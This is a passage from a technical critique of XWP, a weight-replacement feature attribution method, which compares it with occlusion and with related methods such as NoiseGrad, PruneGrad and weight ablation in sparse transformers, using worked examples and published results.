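The same reasoning applies to the dataset in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal, where the gap between a linear model's two weights keeps its initial value. Zero-baseline occlusion passes the gap on to the scores, but XWP subtracts it:

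| Initial weights | Trained model | Occlusion scores at (1, 1) | XWP scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.6·x₁ + 0.4·x₂ | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.4·x₁ + 0.6·x₂ | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (5.5, −5.5) | 6·x₁ − 5·x₂ | 6, −5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The last row shows how far the two methods can differ. Masking feature 1 makes the model output −5, while resetting its weight gives 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. Hase and colleagues objected to scores that depend on the random seed, and in this model XWP scores do not depend on the gap at all.

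Janzing and colleagues would object to the third row, where XWP gives x₂ half the credit even though the trained model, f = x₁, does not depend on x₂. XWP gives this credit because training changed the weight on x₂ by 0.5, from −0.5 to 0. It describes what training changed, which may differ from how the trained model works. The same objection applies when someone wants to know why a speck in the corner spoiled a prediction, since XWP gives the speck a score of 0 even though cleaning the corner would restore the output.

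The advantage also depends on the training settings. Weight decay would bring every model in the table to about 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, so occlusion would give both features a score of 0.5 in every row. XWP restores the initial weights that decay had erased, so its scores would be 0.4 and 0.6 in the first row and −5 and 6 in the last. XWP's scores would therefore depend on the random seed, unlike occlusion's.

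These calculations are for a single-layer model. In a deeper network, the starting weights of the upper layers also influence what the network computes, and XWP leaves those layers trained. So one can't conclude that XWP maps agree across training runs. To test that, researchers would need to train the same network from several seeds and compare the maps.

Like occlusion, XWP gives suppressor variables nonzero scores. In the heartbeat model x₁ − x₂, with input (3, 2) and initial weights of 0.1 and −0.1, the XWP scores are 2.7 and −1.8, compared with 3 and −2 for occlusion. Training moved the suppressor's weight away from its initial value because this improves the predictions, so resetting the weight changes the output and gives the suppressor a score.

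### The sign of XWP^c

On the example network, XWP^c keeps the trained weights of one feature and resets the other two. The printed formula subtracts the resulting output from the original 0.9:

| Weights kept | Sum in unit 1 | Sum in unit 2 | Output after ReLU | XWP^c as printed | Output minus 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| feature 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
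| feature 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 |

Feature 1 is nearly enough on its own, because the network still outputs 0.75 when only that feature has its trained weights. But the printed formula gives feature 1 the lowest score of the three and gives the highest to feature 3, which contributes nothing to the output for this input.

This is a general consequence of the formula. The difference is small when a feature's trained weights are enough to keep the target's probability high, and large when they are useless. With softmax outputs, the sign factor only doubles the difference, so it doesn't correct the order. The printed scores make sense only if a low score means the feature is important.

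The paper's results suggest that its code may use the opposite sign, but the paper links to no code that could confirm this. In an image with a black background, all the black pixels tie under the printed formula, because multiplying by 0 makes their kept weights irrelevant. They would fill most of the top ranks, and masking them with black would leave the output unchanged. The average drop would therefore be close to zero, but Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou report values for XWP^c close to the best in their comparison.

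Reversing the sign corrects the ranking. Another fix is to take the output with only one feature's weights kept and subtract the output with all first-layer weights reset, which is 0.05 here. The last column of the table shows the resulting scores. The order is the same as with the reversed sign, but a feature with value 0 now scores 0, as it does under XWP. Both fixes give all black pixels the same score.

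### Trained layers on top of an untrained one

If all the initial weights were 0, keeping only feature i's trained weights, as XWP^c does, would have the same effect as setting every other feature to 0. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which features can be added. XWP^c therefore corresponds to the orders in which feature i is added first, while XWP, like occlusion, corresponds to those in which it is added last.

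An insertion test also starts from a single feature, and most of its score comes from images far out of distribution. XWP^c leaves the image intact, but the second hidden layer still receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, because the first layer now has random weights instead of trained ones for 783 of the 784 pixels.

For a digit with 100 fully white pixels and initial weights drawn uniformly between −0.036 and 0.036, the 99 pixels with reset weights add a random amount to each hidden unit's sum, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. The one pixel with trained weights contributes at most about 0.15, if the paper's weight plots show the full range of trained weights. In each unit, the learned contribution is therefore usually smaller than the random contribution from the other 99 pixels.

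XWP^c scores every pixel against nearly the same background, so the differences between scores can still be informative. But they reflect how the upper layers respond to one pixel against an arbitrary background, and that background affects the ranking. In the example network, keeping feature 2 raises the output from 0.05 to 0.1. If the signs of the initial weights are reversed, keeping feature 2 lowers the output from −0.05 to −0.3. Reversing the signs therefore moves feature 2 from above feature 3 to below it in the ranking, although the trained weights and the input are the same.

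*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) treats accidentally re-initialised weights as a fault in a network and studies whether explanations help people notice it. The study reset VGG-16 layer by layer, starting from the top. People who saw a model with a reset top layer rejected it because its labels were plainly wrong, and rarely because of the attributions. XWP^c deliberately resets the bottom layer instead, but the resulting network is similar to one with that fault. The outputs of such a network are weak evidence about how the intact network reached its prediction.

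### Saved weights and shared weights

Unlike occlusion, XWP requires both the trained weights and the initial ones, which training overwrites. Developers who want to use it later have to save the initial weights before training starts, or repeat the initialisation with the same random seed and software. Published models usually include only the final weights.

Fresh random weights from the same distribution are not a full substitute for the original ones. If V_i are the new weights, the reset would shift the hidden sums by x_i·(V_i − W°_i − Δ_i). V_i and W°_i would not cancel, so the speck in the corner would again get a random score. This would be zero-baseline occlusion with random noise, and the argument that the blank comes from the model's own past would no longer apply.

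"Untrained" becomes unclear when developers take a pretrained network and train it further on their own data. Resetting a feature's weights to their pretrained values removes only what the further training changed. If the pretrained network already handled a feature well and further training barely changed its weights, the feature would score close to 0 even if the prediction depended on it.

Weight sharing makes this method harder to apply to convolutional networks. In a fully connected network, a pixel's 400 weights multiply only that pixel. In a convolutional network, a 3×3 filter fits into a 28×28 image at 26×26 = 676 positions, so each of its nine weights multiplies 676 different pixels. No weights belong to a single pixel, so resetting the filter would change how the network processes all the pixels at once.

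Transformers share weights too. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every square of the image, so the weight for a square's top-left pixel is also used for the top-left pixel of every other square. A language model looks up the vector for each word in one table. Resetting the entry for "good" would change the vector for every "good" in a review, so the score would not show which occurrence mattered.

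One could avoid this problem by treating each use of a shared weight as a separate copy and resetting only the copies that multiply the chosen pixel. This changes the calculation more than it changes the stored weights, and the algebra above still applies. A pixel with value 0 would still score 0, and small initial weights would still give something close to occlusion with a baseline of 0. Resetting a single occurrence of a word would replace its vector there with the random one from before training, which is occlusion with a random baseline.

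Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou leave convolutional networks and transformers to future work, and write that the method's "true potential" lies in such extensions.

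## What the weight-replacement experiments show

Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou tested XWP and XWP^c with their 784-400-100-10 network on two datasets of 28×28-pixel greyscale images. Typeface MNIST contains printed digits. *Typography-MNIST (TMNIST)* (2022) describes a digit set of this kind with 29,900 images in 2,990 font styles. Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. They compared their methods with occlusion, SHAP, RISE, integrated gradients and LRP, using deletion AUC and the average drop after masking the top-ranked 20% of pixels, or 157 of the 784. The table gives their results, with each method's rank in brackets:

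| Method | Typeface MNIST, average drop (higher is better) | Typeface MNIST, deletion AUC (lower is better) | Fashion-MNIST, average drop | Fashion-MNIST, deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.327 (5) | 0.126 (2) | 0.636 (5) | 0.489 (3) |
| SHAP | **0.357** (1) | **0.095** (1) | 0.633 (6) | 0.491 (4) |
| RISE | 0.330 (4) | 0.170 (6) | 0.622 (7) | 0.564 (7) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.350 (3) | 0.157 (4) | **0.661** (1) | **0.461** (1) |
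| LRP | 0.285 (7) | 0.203 (7) | 0.645 (4) | 0.551 (6) |
| XWP | 0.308 (6) | 0.138 (3) | 0.647 (3) | 0.473 (2) |
| XWP^c | 0.352 (2) | 0.162 (5) | 0.655 (2) | 0.524 (5) |

SHAP leads on both metrics for the digits, and integrated gradients leads on both for the clothes. The paper calls their lead small, which is fair for average drop, but XWP's deletion AUC on the digits is 45% higher than SHAP's.

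### XWP against occlusion

Because Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou designed the two methods to avoid occlusion's faults, the comparison with occlusion matters most. Here a positive number means that the method did better than occlusion:

| Method | Typeface MNIST, average drop | Typeface MNIST, deletion AUC | Fashion-MNIST, average drop | Fashion-MNIST, deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XWP | −0.019 | −0.012 | +0.011 | +0.016 |
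| XWP^c | +0.025 | −0.036 | +0.019 | −0.035 |

Occlusion beats XWP on both metrics for the digits and loses on both for the clothes. The gaps nearly cancel when the two datasets are taken together, leaving occlusion ahead by 0.004 on average drop and XWP ahead by 0.002 on deletion AUC. XWP^c beats occlusion on average drop on both datasets but loses on deletion AUC on both. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that its approach succeeded in "outperforming classical occlusion techniques". They are roughly what we would expect if XWP is zero-baseline occlusion plus a small random term.

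The paper also claims "greater stability" for its two methods but reports no measurement of it. Perhaps the claim refers to how little their ranks change between datasets. XWP^c ranks second on average drop and fifth on deletion AUC on both datasets. But by that measure XWP is less stable than occlusion, because it moves from sixth to third on average drop, while occlusion stays fifth on average drop and moves only one place on deletion AUC.

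The caption of the paper's deletion figure lists XWP^c and occlusion as the next best methods after the leader on each dataset, but in the table the next two are occlusion and XWP, and XWP^c is fifth both times. Either the caption has the wrong variant or the two variants' deletion scores are swapped in the table. If the scores are swapped, XWP did worse than occlusion on deletion AUC on both datasets.

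If the table is right, the two metrics give conflicting results for XWP^c. Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to report such conflicts because no single metric is authoritative. Average drop depends only on which 157 pixels rank highest, while deletion AUC also depends on their order. XWP^c may therefore select a good set of pixels but order them poorly.

Even that would be a respectable result for a method that resets nearly the whole first layer. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits, then returned one layer at a time to its weights from before training. Resetting the first layer was very damaging, but the network tolerated resetting any other layer. XWP^c computes each score from a network with almost all of its first layer reset, yet its two second places suggest that the network's outputs still contain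 some information about which pixels matter.

### Unstated settings

The paper does not state what value replaced the masked pixels in either metric, or what patch size occlusion used. Picard and colleagues found that the replacement value can change how methods rank on the deletion metric. Ancona and colleagues' version of occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time with zero, would be the closest match to XWP. If Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou used larger patches, part of the gap between the methods comes from patch size rather than from weights.

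The deletion test ended just before the curves reached a plateau. Finding that point requires looking at the curves, and the choice of where to stop can determine which method ranks higher. Suppose the outputs during deletion are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for one method and 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for another. After two steps, the first method has the better (lower) mean, 0.45 against 0.50. After four steps, the second does, 0.30 against 0.35.

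The two metrics are also hard to reconcile. SHAP's average drop of 0.357 on the digits means the network kept about 64% of its confidence after losing a fifth of the pixels. If the network started near full confidence and its confidence never rose as pixels were deleted, the first fifth of the deletion steps would contribute at least 0.2 · 0.643 = 0.129 to the deletion AUC as usually defined, but the table gives 0.095 for the whole curve. Different masks for the two metrics, or an area measured only up to the stopping point, could explain the discrepancy.

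Average drop may also be too coarse to distinguish XWP from occlusion on digits. Suppose the test masks with black and a digit covers fewer than 157 pixels. XWP and single-pixel occlusion with black both give every black pixel a score of 0. For either method, the test therefore masks every pixel with a positive score and fills the rest of its 157-pixel quota with pixels that are already black, which doesn't change the image. The two average drops can then differ only because of pixels that get a positive score from one method but not the other.

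### Testing a replacement for masking by masking

Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou object to occlusion because masked images are out of distribution, but both of their metrics, deletion and insertion AUC, also use masked images. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022), which they cite for the objection, raises it against these same metrics.

Such a test can penalise XWP for removing only what training added, which is its main theoretical advantage. In the earlier linear model 0.6·x₁ + 0.4·x₂, whose weights differ only because of their random start, XWP gives both features 0.5 at (1, 1), while occlusion gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Masking feature 1 first gives a deletion AUC of 0.2, and masking feature 2 first gives 0.3. The test therefore favours occlusion for a ranking that comes only from the random initialisation, and XWP can match it only if its tie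 happens to be broken in favour of feature 1.

The paper also describes its heatmaps as cleaner and more interpretable than those of other methods. Neither metric tests this, because both use only the pixels' ranking by score. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation* shows that rescaling a map's values can greatly change how it looks without changing its deletion or insertion AUC. XWP also gives every black pixel a score of 0, so a clean background is partly automatic.

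Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou concede that the datasets make the baseline problem easy to avoid. If 0 stands for black and the background is black, a zero baseline erases a stroke by turning it into background. Inverting the images would be a harder test and simple to run. With black digits on white and black still encoded as 0, XWP and zero-baseline occlusion would both give every fully black stroke pixel a score of 0.

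The abstract claims competitive performance "in identifying image signals", but neither dataset has a planted signal, so the experiment can't distinguish pixels that carry information about the class from suppressors. A small grid with a known signal, such as Haufe and colleagues' 8×8 grid, would suit a fully connected network. The paper also doesn't measure how far a weight reset moves the hidden units from their usual states, so the only support for its claim to avoid out-of-distribution data is that the input is unchanged.

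The experiments also lack a random ranking as a control. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) generates one random map per image and tests whether each attribution method scores significantly better than that map. This control matters because a metric may fail to distinguish random rankings from real methods, as *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* reports for one existing faithfulness metric. On Fashion-MNIST, all seven average drops lie between 0.622 and 0.661. If random masking produced a drop of 0.60, most of each score would come from the masking itself, whereas if it produced 0.20, all seven methods would be finding important pixels.

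### How much maps vary between training runs

The gaps between XWP and occlusion are at most 0.019, and the paper gives no error bars or repeated runs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied reliability measures from psychological testing to metrics of this kind, and found that the metrics can be statistically unreliable and that rankings based on them can be untrustworthy.

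The network is a further source of variation. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained image classifiers 30 times each from different random initial weights and compared the resulting maps. For each image they computed the mean map μ and the standard deviation σ of each pixel's score across the networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

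SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. A ratio below 1 means that the variation between networks is larger than the average map. These are their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.555 | 0.589 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.742 | 0.695 |
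| LIME | 0.772 | 0.997 |
| SHAP | 0.365 | 0.386 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 1.593 | 2.363 |

Only GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from a convolutional layer's activations and gradients, had ratios above 1. In one picture of a golf ball, a single network's gradient highlighted an area that barely overlapped with the mean map, though Woerl and colleagues chose that example by hand. The networks had similar validation accuracies on Imagenette, between 87.4% and 89.1%.

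Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method which closely follows the features one network uses will also show the differences between networks, so SHAP's low ratio doesn't make it a bad method. That variation is legitimate if the aim is to explain a particular network. It becomes a problem when researchers draw a general conclusion about attribution methods from one trained network. Averaging the metric over thousands of test images doesn't solve this problem, because every image passes through the same network.

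Random initial weights were only part of the cause. When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same initial weights and varied only the other random choices in training, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. For each of many designs, they trained 20 small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST. Wider networks gave steadier maps, while extra depth and nonlinearity made the maps noisier.

They left masking-based methods to future work, but a later study includes occlusion. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the order of their training data or their dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). They measured how many top-ranked features two networks shared when both predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets, with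 fully connected networks of two hidden layers, different initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap. The effects of the three sources differed less on image datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, but those experiments used a convolutional network, so either the data or the architecture could explain the change. The closest match to the XWP experiments is the tabular dataset of handwritten digits, stored as 8×8 grids of pixels.

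With very little data, the initial weights can almost entirely determine which features an attribution method selects. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select molecular features related to heat stress in corals. When only the random seed changed, the stability of the selected features was between 0.00 and 0.06, on a scale where 0 means random selection and 1 means identical sets. The paper withdrew a claim from its earlier versions about which type of molecular data mattered most. Typeface MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are far larger, so XWP would probably be less unstable on them, but nobody has measured this.

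### Repeating the test over draws of W°

The initial weights W° influence the trained network, and so affect every attribution method, but they also appear directly in the XWP formula. Repeating the experiment properly therefore requires drawing new initial weights, training a network from them, computing the XWP maps with those same weights, and scoring every method on that network.

Repeating the experiment could also reveal an advantage that deletion AUC does not show. In the linear example, reversing the signs of the initial weights swaps occlusion's two scores, giving it a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 across the two runs. XWP's scores stay the same, so they have no noise, although enough weight decay would make XWP the noisier method. Experiments would need to determine which case better describes a network with two hidden layers, and the result would be better evidence for or against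 XWP than another deletion score.

It would take less compute to keep one trained network and replace only the W° in the formula with new random draws. The spread of the results would show how strongly the random term affects the ranking, though the results would not be true XWP scores.

Repeating the experiment in full would take modest compute. The network has about 355,000 weights, and Woerl and colleagues trained their much larger networks on one PC with one graphics card. If the difference in deletion AUC between XWP and occlusion had a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs, a dozen runs would bring two standard errors below the 0.012 gap on the digits. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the spread across networks alongside any averaged map, for example as the share of networks in which a feature ranks near the top.

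### An all-zero map

Weight randomisation, the usual check that needs no masking, requires care with XWP. If the whole network is returned to W°, resetting a feature's weights changes nothing, so every XWP and XWP^c score is 0. The map would change in this way even if the original had been useless, so XWP passes this form of the check by construction.

The usual measures don't handle a map of zeros well either. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps from before and after randomisation by the rank correlation of their absolute scores and by the similarity of their local edge directions. A map of zeros has no ranking and no edges, so neither measure is defined.

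A more informative check would put random weights V into the network while the formula still resets to the original W°. Resetting pixel i would then shift the hidden sums by x_i·(W°_i − V_i), which is 0 for black pixels and generally nonzero for the others. The map would therefore keep the shape of the digit, and its edges could resemble those of the original map even if the order of the scores had changed completely. LIME and a version of SHAP gave similar results on two image classifiers in *Playing the network backward*. The rank correlation was low, but the edge similarity was about 0.86 because both methods use superpixels that come from the image.

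## Other methods that perturb weights or hidden units

XWP turns a change of weights directly into a feature score. Most other methods that alter a trained network do so for a different purpose, and only some of them end with a score for each input feature:

| What changes | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One feature's first-layer weights (XWP) | Remove what the network learned about that feature | A score for the feature |
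| All the weights, by random noise (NoiseGrad) | Steady an existing attribution method | An average of that method's maps |
| The hidden units that matter least for one input (PruneGrad) | Simplify the network before taking its gradient | The gradient of what remains, used as a map |
| One weight or one component of the weights, for all inputs | Find out what that part of the network does | A description of the part, without feature scores |

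### Averaging maps over noisy networks

SmoothGrad averages an attribution over noisy copies of the input. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, put the noise in the weights instead. Let E(x, W) be the map that some attribution method produces for the input x on a network with weights W. Their map is

NoiseGrad(x) = (1/M) · Σ_m E(x, W·η_m),

where each of the M draws η_m multiplies every weight by its own Gaussian random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ.

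The idea of adding noise to the weights came from an observation about SmoothGrad, which works best when the noise is 10% to 20% of the input's range, enough to change many of the network's predictions. Bykov and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad gets much of its information from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes and the output is steepest. Adding noise to the weights moves the boundary, bringing it close to the input in some of the noisy networks.

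In the example network, both hidden units are active at the input (1, 0.5, 0), so the gradient for feature 2 is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. But unit 2's sum is only 0.1, so noise with σ = 0.3 switches the unit off in about 18% of the noisy networks. The gradient for feature 2 averages 0.4 in those networks and about −0.13 across all the noisy networks. In a linear model, which has no cut-offs, the noise would average out and leave the gradient unchanged.

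NoiseGrad works with any attribution method, and it keeps that method's faults. With occlusion, for instance, every noisy network still receives masked inputs.

Users must choose σ, and Bykov and colleagues suggest setting it by the loss of accuracy. They define the relative accuracy drop as

AD(σ) = 1 − [accuracy(σ) − chance] / [accuracy(0) − chance]

and recommend the σ at which it is about 5%. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, this means adding noise until accuracy falls to 86%. The rule needs only labelled data, so nobody has to judge the maps to set it.

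To test the maps, they pasted handwritten digits onto small photographs. They spread the photographs evenly over the ten digits, so the background carried no information about the label. The localisation score is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall in the digit's region. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the scores of masked pixels and the resulting change in output. The results are averages over 256 test images, with the absolute gradient as the underlying method:

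| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| Both kinds of noise (FusionGrad) | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

SmoothGrad achieves nearly all of NoiseGrad's gain in localisation, so adding noise to the weights helps little there. NoiseGrad ranked the digit's pixels better than SmoothGrad on all six network architectures, but by only 0.001 to 0.022 on a scale where 1 is perfect. NoiseGrad's gain in faithfulness over the plain gradient is about 0.02, while the scores of individual images vary by about 0.15. The faithfulness test also masks pixels, so it has the faults of masking. NoiseGrad's clearest advantage is stability, as expected from averaging.

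It is also unclear which network the map explains. Bykov and colleagues regard the noisy networks as a rough sample of the networks that would fit the training data, and argue that averaging over them gives a broader view of the features behind a prediction. They admit that multiplying the weights by noise is a crude way to get this sample. Someone who has to explain a decision by one deployed network may not want an average over noisy copies of it.

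### The spread of the maps

Later work used the same kind of noise to measure how uncertain an attribution is. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, added Gaussian noise to the last layer's weights and recorded how much the map e varied. They tested a digit classifier with 640 such weights and a small regression network, trained on data about cars, with 64. Their measure is

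uncertainty = (sum of the variances of all m scores) / (m · ‖e‖²),

where ‖e‖² is the sum of the squared scores in the original map.

A linear approximation predicted the uncertainty of all five methods well when the noise was in the weights. When the noise was in the input, only occlusion followed the approximation on both datasets. On the digits, the maps of the gradient-based methods varied as much under tiny noise as under larger noise until Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLUs from the classifier.

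The gradient jumps when a ReLU switches on or off. In the example network, the gradient for feature 2 jumps from −0.2 to 0.4 when unit 2 switches off, while the output and the occlusion scores change gradually. This counts in occlusion's favour, although the experiment tested only stability, on just ten inputs from each dataset.

### Pruning the network for one input

Pruning normally makes a network smaller and faster for all inputs. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) pruned the network separately for each input. Their method, PruneGrad, keeps the hidden units that matter most for one prediction and uses the gradient of the remaining network as the attribution map.

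Let the mask M contain a 1 for every hidden unit that stays and a 0 for every unit whose output becomes 0. The aim is to

minimise |f(x; M) − f(x)|, with at most κ ones in M.

A network with m hidden units has 2^m possible masks, so PruneGrad approximates the solution. It considers each unit separately and estimates the effect of removing it from the gradient:

|f(x with unit i set to 0) − f(x)| ≈ |n_i · ∂f/∂n_i|,

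where n_i is the unit's output on x. In effect, this is zero-baseline occlusion of a hidden unit, with a straight line in place of the second run of the network. One backward pass gives the scores for all the units. PruneGrad sets the lowest-scoring units to 0, and another backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the input.

In the example network, unit 1 scores 1.0 and unit 2 scores 0.1, so PruneGrad would remove unit 2 first:

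| Network | Output | Gradient for feature 1 | Gradient for feature 2 | Gradient for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Without unit 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.0 |

The output changes by only 11%, but the score of feature 2 changes sign because unit 2 was the only path through which feature 2 lowered the output. A small change in output therefore doesn't guarantee that the map still describes the complete network. Feature 3 has the largest score in both rows although its value is 0. PruneGrad can thus give nonzero scores to black pixels, which zero-baseline occlusion cannot. However, it measures the pruned network's sensitivity to each feature rather than the feature's contribution.

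Khakzar and colleagues removed 70% of the units of a ResNet-50, which changed its output on ImageNet photographs by 15% on average. They could remove about half the units without changing the output.

Khakzar and colleagues justify their method by its effect on small changes to the input. In the complete network, such a change can raise the output by activating units that had nothing to do with the original prediction. They used gradient steps to find the small changes that raised the output most, then used ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, to check whether the affected pixels were important. The pixels found using the complete network were unimportant. When the researchers first removed only the units that were inactive on the original image, the search found pixels that were more important.

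Removing inactive units doesn't change the output or the gradient at the original image, because an inactive ReLU outputs zero and passes no gradient back. The difference must therefore come from units that the altered images would have activated, even though the alterations were small. A grey patch changes the image much more.

Khakzar and colleagues state that PruneGrad outperformed the other methods on all their benchmarks. In their ROAR results, however, the basic version beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients but not GradCAM. Only a variant that scores a hidden layer and enlarges the result beat GradCAM. They attribute this to smoothness, because a smooth map covers an object completely instead of leaving parts of it visible to the retrained network, as a grainy map does.

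### Inactive units that become active

Two years later, much the same group showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) that the pruning objective has a flaw, because a pruned network can reproduce the original output through units that were inactive on the original input.

A network with four hidden units is enough to show how. Suppose units a and b both output 1 and feed into two further units, c = ReLU(a − 2b) and d = ReLU(b). The network's output is c + d:

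| Units kept | Value of c | Value of d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b and d | removed | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 1 | removed | 1 |

In the complete network, b produces the whole output through d. Removing b also removes the inhibition that kept c inactive, so a and c can produce the same output. The pruning objective is 0 for both pairs, so it can't distinguish b and d from a and c, which contributed nothing to the original prediction.

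To find out how bad this can get, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm designed to fail. At each step it removes the least important unit that is still active, so inactive units remain and can become active later. They ran it on the image classifier VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the units. About 69% of the kept units had been inactive on the original image. With an existing method that learns a gate for every unit, the figure was about 8% when the gates started fully open. Although the pruning objective allows a result as bad as 69%, the 8% is a better guide to what happens with a method that isn't designed to fail.

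PruneGrad avoids this fault because its approximation gives an inactive unit (n_i = 0) a score of 0, and because it computes all the scores before it removes any units. But setting units to 0 still changes the sums in later layers, so the remaining units may have values they did not have on the original input.

The 2021 paper's remedy is to select units by their contribution and freeze all the others at the values they had in the complete network. This leaves every hidden unit's value unchanged and only stops the gradient from passing through the frozen units. Khakzar and colleagues prove that, if all the selected units are active, the resulting network is linear in some region around the input, so its gradient is constant there. They use this gradient as the attribution map. They measured contributions either by |n_i · ∂f/∂n_i| or by integrated gradients applied to the hidden units.

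The table gives the area under the accuracy curve in ROAR, where lower is better, for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and photographs of birds (Birdsnap):

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on the input | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| GradCAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Frozen network, units selected by gradient times activation | 0.580 | 0.117 |
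| Frozen network, units selected by integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| The same, with the map smoothed afterwards | 0.524 | 0.090 |

Scoring hidden units instead of pixels made a large difference. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is because a hidden unit responds to a group of related pixels, so removing it removes their joint effect. On ROAR, the maps scored about as well as GradCAM's, and scored better on both datasets only after smoothing. Smoothing probably helped because ROAR gives smooth maps better scores.

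They also argue that 0 is a better baseline for a hidden unit than black is for a pixel, because a ReLU unit outputs 0 when the pattern it detects is missing. That is reasonable, but setting a unit to 0 can't measure the effect of a unit that already outputs 0, just as occluding with black can't measure the effect of a black pixel. If a classifier recognises a horse partly because its stripe detector is inactive, the detector still gets a score of 0. Also, if a unit is active on nearly every image, the layers above it may never have received a 0 from it in training.

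### Ablating single weights in language models

Researchers have recently studied what weights in language models do by removing them, usually by setting them to 0. This is called ablation. It reveals little in most transformers, because each weight takes part in many unrelated computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore compares two small transformers, whose training forced 98% to 99% of the weights to 0, with two ordinary dense ones.

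One method ablates one nonzero weight at a time, runs the model on a large body of text and records how much its next-word predictions change at each position. A language model then reads the passages with the largest changes and writes up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters. For one weight in a model of program code, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

To test a rule, they restored the weight only at the positions where the rule held. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model, L_abl the loss with the weight ablated everywhere and L_rule the loss with the weight restored where the rule holds. Then

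recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_abl − L₀).

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight restored only where the rule does not hold. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse score is at most 0.25 and the rule holds at no more than half of all positions. Suppose ablation raises the loss by 0.0010, restoring the weight where the rule holds cuts the rise to 0.0001, and restoring it everywhere else cuts the rise only to 0.0008. Recovery is then 0.9 and the inverse score is 0.2, so the weight passes on both scores.

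The share of weights that passed depended heavily on how strict the test was:

| Model | Same text the rule came from | New text | Reliably, over ten more samples of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, program code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which is higher than the strictest test supports for the two sparse models. The rates also changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules. The four models kept the same order throughout, so the difference between sparse and dense models is better established than any single percentage.

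These results attribute an output to a mechanism, meaning a part of the network that does a particular job, rather than to input features. The rule about "import" and "from" describes one weight over a whole body of text. It doesn't measure how much the word "import" in one program contributed to the next prediction, or how that contribution compares with those of the surrounding words. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that their rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

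### Ablation and patching can disagree

Activation patching, a common alternative to ablation, replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares patching with low-rank ablation, which removes one or a few directions from a weight matrix.

The theory begins with a simplified model in which component i adds β_i·α_i(x) to a decision score, and the sign of the total determines the answer. Suppose the score is positive on input A and negative on input B. Then

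patching component i from A into B changes B's score by β_i · [α_i(A) − α_i(B)],

ablating component i changes B's score by −β_i · α_i(B).

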